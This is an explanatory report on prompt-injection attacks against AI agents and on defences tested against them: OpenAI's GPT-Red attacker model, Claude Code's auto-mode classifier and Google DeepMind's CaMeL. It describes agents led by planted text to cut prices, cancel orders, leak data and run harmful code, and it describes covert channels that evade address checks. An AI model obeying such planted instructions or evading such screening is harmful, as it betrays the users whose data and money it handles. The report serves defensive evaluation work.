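The first two results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Both tests hide instructions in what a tool returns to the model, which is how Radware's email reached Deep Research. GPT-5.1, an earlier model, had failed 35% of the connector attacks and 58% of the others, so the improvement is large. OpenAI has since retired both tests on the grounds that recent models' scores were too close to perfect to be informative. That reason seems not to fit the second test, which Sol still failed 9% of the time in June.

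A perfect score on known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, as the third row shows. For that row, OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training the attacker alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and still finishing the user's task, so each side forces the other to improve. OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on a replica of the scenarios from a public competition reported by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers found one in 13%.

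It also works on live systems. OpenAI had it develop an attack on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office, then used the attack on the real agent, which cut prices to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order. An attacker who can build a reasonably accurate copy of a product can therefore make most of their failed attempts in private.

Sol had stopped every known connector attack, but 3.77% of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports slightly lower rates for the smaller models, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Luna had been the worst of the three on the older search test, so neither result is a good guide to which model a cautious user should pick. The case against GPT-5.5 is clearer. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model up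 to and including GPT-5.5, which Willison found still available in Work in late August.

Astra cut the failure rate to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of Sol's. But OpenAI trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, so the test partly measures how well Astra has learned to resist GPT-Red in particular.

Gray Swan's test is less open to that objection because the attacks came from outside OpenAI. The firm chose 1,810 attacks from its own competitions. They covered coding, computer use and other tools, and some aimed to steal data or make payments. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Sol in 27.0% of scenarios, and against Astra in 8.5%. Anthropic's July system card reported 20.0% for Sol over the same number of attempts, so the figures vary with the attacks and settings. Astra's 8.5% is still the most useful figure here for someone deciding whether to link a mailbox, because it means a persistent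 attacker with good methods would succeed in about one scenario in twelve.

OpenAI's most realistic tests are of dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September. Each dot runs on Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and handles recurring work through connected tools, much like a scheduled task in Work. OpenAI sent each of 100 simulated dots 500 emails, including 166 attacks by GPT-Red, and none of the attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly refined a single email based on the dot's responses, and all 2,638 valid attempts failed.

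In 2025, after a long run of failures, ShadowLeak's researchers reached a 100% success rate against Deep Research by refining an email by hand. None of the 100 dots tested failed, which is clearly an improvement, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per dot, and the attacker was again the one whose attacks OpenAI uses in training. Human testers could not get dots to send data to outside domains in general, but they did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI changed its instructions to the agent and retested some of the scenarios. It acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain, which typically require a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques.

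Data can also get out without an attacker. The Astra card includes a test that OpenAI originally designed for Work, made up of realistic office tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. OpenAI ran it with and without the confirmation policy, the default instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask. For Sol, the policy cut the rate of data exfiltration from 14.1% to 8.8%. For Astra, it did not reduce exfiltration (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it), but it cut unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%.

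OpenAI does not explain the contrast. A likely reason is that a purchase is easy to recognize as needing confirmation, while pasting the wrong paragraph into a shared document looks like ordinary work. The confirmation policy can help only when the model detects that it is about to disclose something, and a competent attacker would try to prevent detection.

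## Designs that screen each action or divide the agent

ChatGPT Work relies largely on its model to resist hostile text. Two other kinds of design also keep all three conditions of the lethal trifecta but limit what a deceived model can do. One uses a second model to judge each action before the agent takes it, and Anthropic has published the most evidence for this kind. The other splits the agent so that the part that reads untrusted text cannot choose the actions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known example of this kind.

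### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's computer and reads whatever files and web pages its task requires. At first it asked the user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes an alternative that the company previewed in March 2026 and that has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August.

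In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model checks each action and tries to block any that is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Other checks scan outside material for attempts to hijack Claude and add a warning before Claude reads it.

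Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outsider. A user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The protection still depends on the classifier recognizing that an action would leak something, so it is not a deterministic control.

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that people are worse at this job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same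 ones. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode's would have stopped only six more commands. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

People protecting their own files might take more care than paid testers in a practice environment, but real users don't look very careful either. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips approvals altogether. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, though this is weak evidence of carelessness because most of the requests are harmless. The confirmations in ChatGPT agent also relied on users' attention, but they came less often, and most people can judge an email more easily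 than a line of code.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes.

### What the outside testers held back

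Two outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks, including attempts to steal data, into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks that Apollo shared to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on a second set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the new version caught about half the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

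Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. That caveat is fair for an agent's own mistakes, but it applies less to data theft, since a thief would also look for weak points.

The result that drew the most attention came from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs did not share its 72 scenarios with Anthropic, and it ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts. An attack succeeded if it led to an irreversible action such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not in the comparison, so they were new to every model tested.

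| Models and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

In the second row, the Claude models resisted almost every attempt without any permission checks. If three models each faced 720 attempts, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the zero in the first row is evidence about how Anthropic trained its models more than about the classifier.

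The Codex rows are more informative about screening. Auto-review, OpenAI's own screener, cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, about 70%. Nobody has published a comparable test of the Auto-review feature in ChatGPT Work. The Codex figure may also be out of date, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published. Trajectory Labs also supplied its own browser connection for both companies' agents, so the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser products.

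The ten runs of each scenario are much alike, so the effective sample is closer to 72 than to 720. No failures in 72 scenarios is compatible with a weakness in up to about 4% of such scenarios. The attackers also could not adapt to the models, unlike Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks and beat most of the published defences they tested.

### Objections to auto mode

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve each action, but objects that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also distinguishes an agent that deletes the wrong files by accident from an attacker who plants instructions, which worries him more. Anthropic's article treats the two problems together. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called the article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would love to believe that but wanted more independent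 confirmation.

Willison gave the example of a project whose setup instructions tell the agent to install an outside software package that steals the data. Installing packages is routine, so a classifier has little basis for flagging the command. He was not sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, had already tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not. Anthropic had reported that, in real use, the classifier missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped. The study found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because auto mode did not check the agent's changes to files. However, it tested an early version, and its deliberately ambiguous requests are harder than typical ones.

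Later in August, Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run harmful code with Opus 5 in auto mode. He reported success rates of 60% to 80%, but Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each rate came from only five runs. Three successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. According to Willison (2026), Claude noticed the harmful program in a few runs and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked Claude from doing so.

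Willison later accepted a reader's point that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker's site. He agreed with Rehberger that the safe course is to run agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords or keys within reach, which removes conditions of the trifecta.

This now concerns people other than programmers, because Anthropic said on 22 October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic has published auto mode test results only for Claude Code.

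### How CaMeL divides the agent

A classifier has to recognize a bad action to stop it, but other defences restrict what the agent can do whether or not anything recognizes an attack. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against adaptive attacks in *AutoDojo*. One filter stopped every attack in a fixed set on a small OpenAI model but let through 28% of the adapted attacks. Some of the restrictive designs held up much better, though they often made the agent less useful.

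CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a restrictive design that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It builds on an idea Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model has the tools and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the DeepMind researchers found a hole in his version and closed it. The system works in five steps:

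1. The privileged model, or planner, reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that sets out every step.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and operates the tools. The planner never sees what the tools return.
3. Where the program needs something out of an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, or reader. The reader has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
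4. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in the name. A value worked out from an untrusted text inherits its tag.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a security policy to the tagged values. The policy allows the action or denies it, and the system can ask the user about a doubtful case.

In the DeepMind researchers' example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes might have added hidden instructions.

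| Step in the program | What carries it out | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | Interpreter | Nothing, but the notes get an "untrusted" tag |
| Extract the document's name | Reader | The name of a different document |
| Extract Bob's address | Reader | The attacker's own address |
| Fetch the document | Interpreter | A different document, tagged with the people who may read it |
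| Send the document to the address | Interpreter, after the policy check | Nothing, if the policy stops an unknown recipient |

If the hidden text also contains an instruction to fetch the user's password-reset emails, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that opens the mailbox. Willison's original design gave the same protection, but it would have sent the document to the attacker, because the reader had supplied a plausible address and the design didn't check where that address came from.

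The attacker can still have the wrong document sent to the real Bob if the policy allows Bob to read it. Bob's real address also comes from the notes, as the false one does, so the tags alone aren't enough to tell them apart. If Bob isn't already a trusted contact, the user has to approve the message, but the approval request can at least name the one document and address involved.

CaMeL could also handle the client briefing that OpenAI suggested when it launched ChatGPT agent. The planner can write a program that reads the calendar, has the reader extract the clients' names, searches for news about each one and summarizes the results. The policy would let the names go to the search engine and keep everything else in the calendar private. A hostile news page could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't make the program open another address.

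### What the tests of CaMeL found

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with injections planted in the material the agent reads. The results agree well on security but differ widely on how many ordinary tasks the systems complete. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67% on the same benchmark under CaMeL's strict policy.

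The gap probably reflects the setup, since the *SecureClaw* researchers were proposing a rival design, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks, and had to adapt CaMeL to a test harness built for other kinds of agent. CaMeL was even less useful in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), where it completed only 13% of tasks when there was no attack. It did hold attacks that tamper with the user's own task to a success rate of about 1%. The paper's researchers wrote the security policies for their own tasks, as any company adopting CaMeL would have to.

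An agent that works by looking at a screen is harder to divide, because it normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. They report keeping up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, counting a task as done if any of five attempts worked. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, the divided agent solved 62 in five attempts and 31 (28%) on the first, which is the only attempt a browser agent's user normally gets.

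Dividing the agent did not make the screen-reading version completely safe either. The attacker can't add a step to the program but can fool the part that reads the screen into choosing the wrong branch. In one test, an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice got the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Policies help little here, because a command to click at a point on the screen can't be checked without knowing what is there.

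The guarantee can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on the use of data. The first agent fetched a summary of job applicants from a database and passed it to an agent that sends messages. The second agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so its planner read a hostile line from the database, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data between agents separately fixes this. On a larger set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and never with the fix. The fix made the agents less useful, but only modestly for the strongest models.

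CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so it would have done little to protect the victims in Check Point's demonstration, who pasted a hostile prompt into ChatGPT themselves. Tallam and Miller add that a program can leak a secret through its behaviour, for example by fetching a page a number of times equal to a secret number. The same kind of covert channel got past checks on web addresses.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

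CaMeL tries to protect a general-purpose agent. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that such agents can offer reliable safety guarantees when built on current language models, and recommend building narrower ones. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to follow it.

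| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only something simple, such as yes or no |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools while another, without tools, reads untrusted text |
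| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL |
| Context minimization | The software deletes the user's request once it has served its purpose, in case it contains an injection |

The paper applies the patterns to an assistant for email and calendars. The researchers argue that fixing the plan in advance would reduce its usefulness only slightly, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. But if the user asks for a reply to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could still change the reply's contents, perhaps by adding private information in invisible characters. Splitting the assistant into two models does not prevent this, because the model that reads the email may also draft the reply and have access to private material. CaMeL's tags are meant for this case, since they record which private material went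 into the draft and who may read it.

### Whether a consumer product has done this

No consumer assistant is known to divide its agent as CaMeL does. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* reports that no CaMeL implementation is ready for production and that no mainstream coding agent has adopted these patterns. Sophos sells security services, but its account fits what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published. Willison pointed out in 2025 that CaMeL and the six patterns don't help end users, who can't rebuild the products they use.

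Google's Chrome browser has come closest. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that checks each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that doesn't serve the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. Google says CaMeL and the two-model idea partly inspired the design.

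But the main model still reads the pages and decides what to do next, and Parker acknowledges that this makes it inherently vulnerable to injection. Chrome therefore isolates the screener but leaves the planner exposed, whereas CaMeL isolates the planner. Such a screener should catch an agent that opens a bank's site during a search for recipes. Theft is harder to catch when it is part of an action the user asked for, such as a reply with an extra paragraph containing private data.

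Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use during a task. Google's design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, so data from an unrelated site should never reach the model. The first version included only the second list. Like Safe Url, Chrome has a deterministic check that restricts addresses the model writes to known, public ones. Parker gives no success rates for attacks on the finished system.

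### What ChatGPT's users would give up

If OpenAI divided ChatGPT's agent in this way, summaries and research would suffer least, because their steps are predictable. A plan to summarize the day's mail has no step that opens a web address, so ShadowLeak would probably have failed. But if asked to check every possible source, as in Radware's test, the planner might include a step to open links found in the mail. Protection would then depend on the policy for those links.

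The biggest loss would be tasks in which someone else's text determines the work. A divided agent could list the action items in an inbox, but it couldn't carry them out, because the planner would never read them. The user would have to turn each item into a new request. Scheduled tasks that respond to incoming email would work only if the response were the same every time. Many people want an agent so that they don't have to spell out the details, but Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user leaves the choice of action to whatever the agent reads.

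Users would also wait longer and might pay more. Foerster and colleagues' version used about 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Because CaMeL applies a policy only when a tool is about to run, a long task can fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the whole program before it starts, which is possible because the planner writes it in advance.

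Someone also has to write the policies. Willison is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do it. The DeepMind researchers list this burden and the fatigue of repeated approvals among CaMeL's limits. A company such as OpenAI could supply default policies for mail, calendars and files, but it couldn't know which folders a particular client may see.

A divided agent could at least ask users better questions, since it can show them the whole plan before it acts. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections must be about the approach rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.
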